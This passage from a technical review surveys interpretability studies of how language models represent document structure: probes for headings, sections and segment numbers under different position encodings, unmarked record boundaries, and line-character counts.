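Each probe had two controls. In one, the model processed each heading or paragraph without the rest of the paper. In the other, the model kept its trained embeddings, but its other weights were random. The table shows the accuracy of six of the seven probes on LongT5, in per cent.

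| Property | Whole paper | Element alone | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section heading, subheading or paragraph | 95.3 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
| Place among the elements of its section | 92.0 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| Depth in the hierarchy | 87.9 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| Whether one element is the parent of the other | 86.1 | 83.8 | 81.5 |
| Whether two elements have the same parent | 65.9 | 50.8 | 57.4 |
| Number of steps between two elements | 43.0 | 34.7 | 33.5 |

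Probes scored highest on headings, but their accuracy on an element's place in its section is more informative. A heading is short and often consists of a word like "Methods", so a probe can recognize it with little help from the model. An element's place in its section depends on what surrounds it, and giving the model the whole paper raised accuracy on this task by 31 points. LED showed the same pattern, with a gain of 21 points.

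The probe for a shared parent did surprisingly badly, given that another probe could usually tell whether one element was the parent of another. Buchmann and colleagues suggest that combining the parent information from two elements is difficult. This may be a limitation of the linear probe, which could fail even if the vectors contained all the parent information. Suppose each paragraph's vector contained a 0 if the paragraph was in the first section and a 1 if it was in the second. A linear probe on two paragraphs multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results. The scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) then always have the same total as the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the probe can't rank both matching pairs above both mixed ones.

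The researchers then added explicit markers and trained the models further. On a task of finding evidence in reports of clinical studies, LongT5's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false answers, was 70.4 without markers. Putting the same separator token in front of every heading and paragraph raised it to 75.9, and the best combination of more informative labels raised it to 77.2. Marking where headings and paragraphs begin, without identifying them, therefore accounted for most of the gain. On a task of judging the outcome of a clinical comparison, however, LongT5's accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly when markers were added.

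### Segment numbers and position encoding

Whether a probe can tell how far a text has progressed depends strongly on how the model encodes position. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained four small encoders from scratch on about 22 billion tokens. The first used rotary encoding. The second added a learned number to each attention score, based on the distance between the tokens. The third used learned position vectors, like GPT-2. The fourth stored position in 48 numbers, separate from the 720 for content, and also used the distance-based numbers.

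The researchers numbered the segments of each 512-token text, starting a new segment after every sentence or line break. They fitted linear probes to predict a token's segment number. The table gives the R² for each of the six layers. An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction.

| Position encoding | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
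| Distance-based | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Learned position vectors | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Separate position numbers | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | – |

(In the last layer of the fourth model, training does not affect the position numbers, so the researchers left them out. The content numbers alone scored 0.18.)

The high scores in the table may mostly reflect a token's position in the text, so they don't show that any of the models counts sentences. If sentences average 25 tokens, token 240 is probably in about the tenth sentence, so a probe can estimate the segment number from position alone. Probes for a token's position in the whole text gave almost the same pattern, from 0.99 in the first layer with learned position vectors to 0.10 with rotary encoding.

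A third probe is more informative because it predicts how far a token is through its own sentence. It scored between 0.63 and 0.80 in the middle layers of all four models, including the one with rotary encoding. Position in the whole text can't explain these scores, because in the fourth model the position numbers alone scored at most 0.06, while the content numbers did about as well as the full vector. All four models must have learned something about where sentences begin and end, although this is easier for an encoder, which has access to both ends.

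The fourth model also shows some evidence of representing segments in addition to simple position. In plots of its position numbers, tokens from the same sentence moved closer together from layer to layer. This grouping didn't appear in another version trained with feed-forward networks that could not mix position with content. The model therefore seems to use the text itself, such as punctuation, to turn plain positions into segments.

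The low scores for rotary encoding may not apply to decoders like Llama. A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so if a head spreads its attention evenly, the first token gets a tenth of the weight at position 10 and a hundredth at position 100. A decoder can therefore infer positions without position encoding, which an encoder can't do in this way. Lequeu and colleagues chose encoders partly for this reason, and they trained only small ones.

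### Finding breaks without markers

None of these probes shows whether a model responds to a boundary that has no marker. Vegeto's method of removing the earlier text recovered 47.7% of the joined records, which is some evidence that models do respond to such boundaries. The test was fairly strict, because a record counted as recovered only if one predicted piece contained at least 90% of it and little else.

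The result was about the same, at 48.7%, after one program turned the text into page images and another read it back. Measuring the change in the probability of the actual next tokens, instead of the change in hidden states, recovered 42.6%. The signal also grew with depth, so the boundaries are not just a property of the input tokens. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, the difference in predictions between chosen cuts and other possible cuts was 0.12 when Vegeto scored the cuts with an early layer and 0.41 with one three-quarters of the way through the model.

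The method had no advantage on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Vegeto tried to recover the main sections of 50 articles and scored the results with P_k, the share of sentence pairs a fixed distance apart that a method wrongly places in the same section or in different sections. The error was 0.338, compared with 0.340 for a method based on changes in meaning. Making no cuts gave a lower error of 0.304, partly because P_k penalizes false cuts, and a model trained specifically for the task had reached 0.182.

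This makes sense because the sections of an article often depend on each other. A section on a scientist's later career may begin with "she" and rely on the previous section for her name. The evidence is also limited to text soon after a cut. In a test on Qwen3.5 4B, scores from the first 24 tokens after a cut did not reliably predict how much the removed text mattered to later tokens.

### Which units models track precisely

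The studies differ both in how precisely they could recover a unit and in what they did to the model.

| Unit | What researchers could recover | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in a line | The count, with a typical error of 5 characters after an early layer | Probes, features and interventions on the count |
| Next paragraph | Usually the subject, seldom the details | Decoders applied to whole hidden states |
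| Headings and sections | An element's place in its section, but not reliably which elements belong together | Probes |
| Segment number | Nearly exact or hardly at all, depending on the position encoding | Probes |
| Unmarked break between records | About half of the records | Removal of all earlier text |

Only the line study changed a model's estimate of a specific quantity and found that the predicted boundary changed with it. ParaScopes and Vegeto's method also intervene, but they move or remove everything at once, so they can't identify which part of a hidden state represents the unit. The results on document hierarchy and segment numbers rest mainly on probes, as do some smaller findings by Gurnee and colleagues, who recovered table row and column numbers from Haiku but did not test whether its predictions depend on them.

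Next-token prediction may explain why the line count is so precise. Predicting a line break one word too early or too late immediately raises the model's loss, so an accurate count helps in every text with a fixed line width. Whether the current sentence is the ninth or the tenth rarely affects the next token.

However, a weak probe result doesn't prove that a model lacks a precise representation. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaks with probes and failed, because they were looking for a mixture of token position and line width that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly. They also hadn't expected the line width to appear only at the line breaks. Researchers who look for representations of sections or documents could just as easily test the wrong quantity or token.
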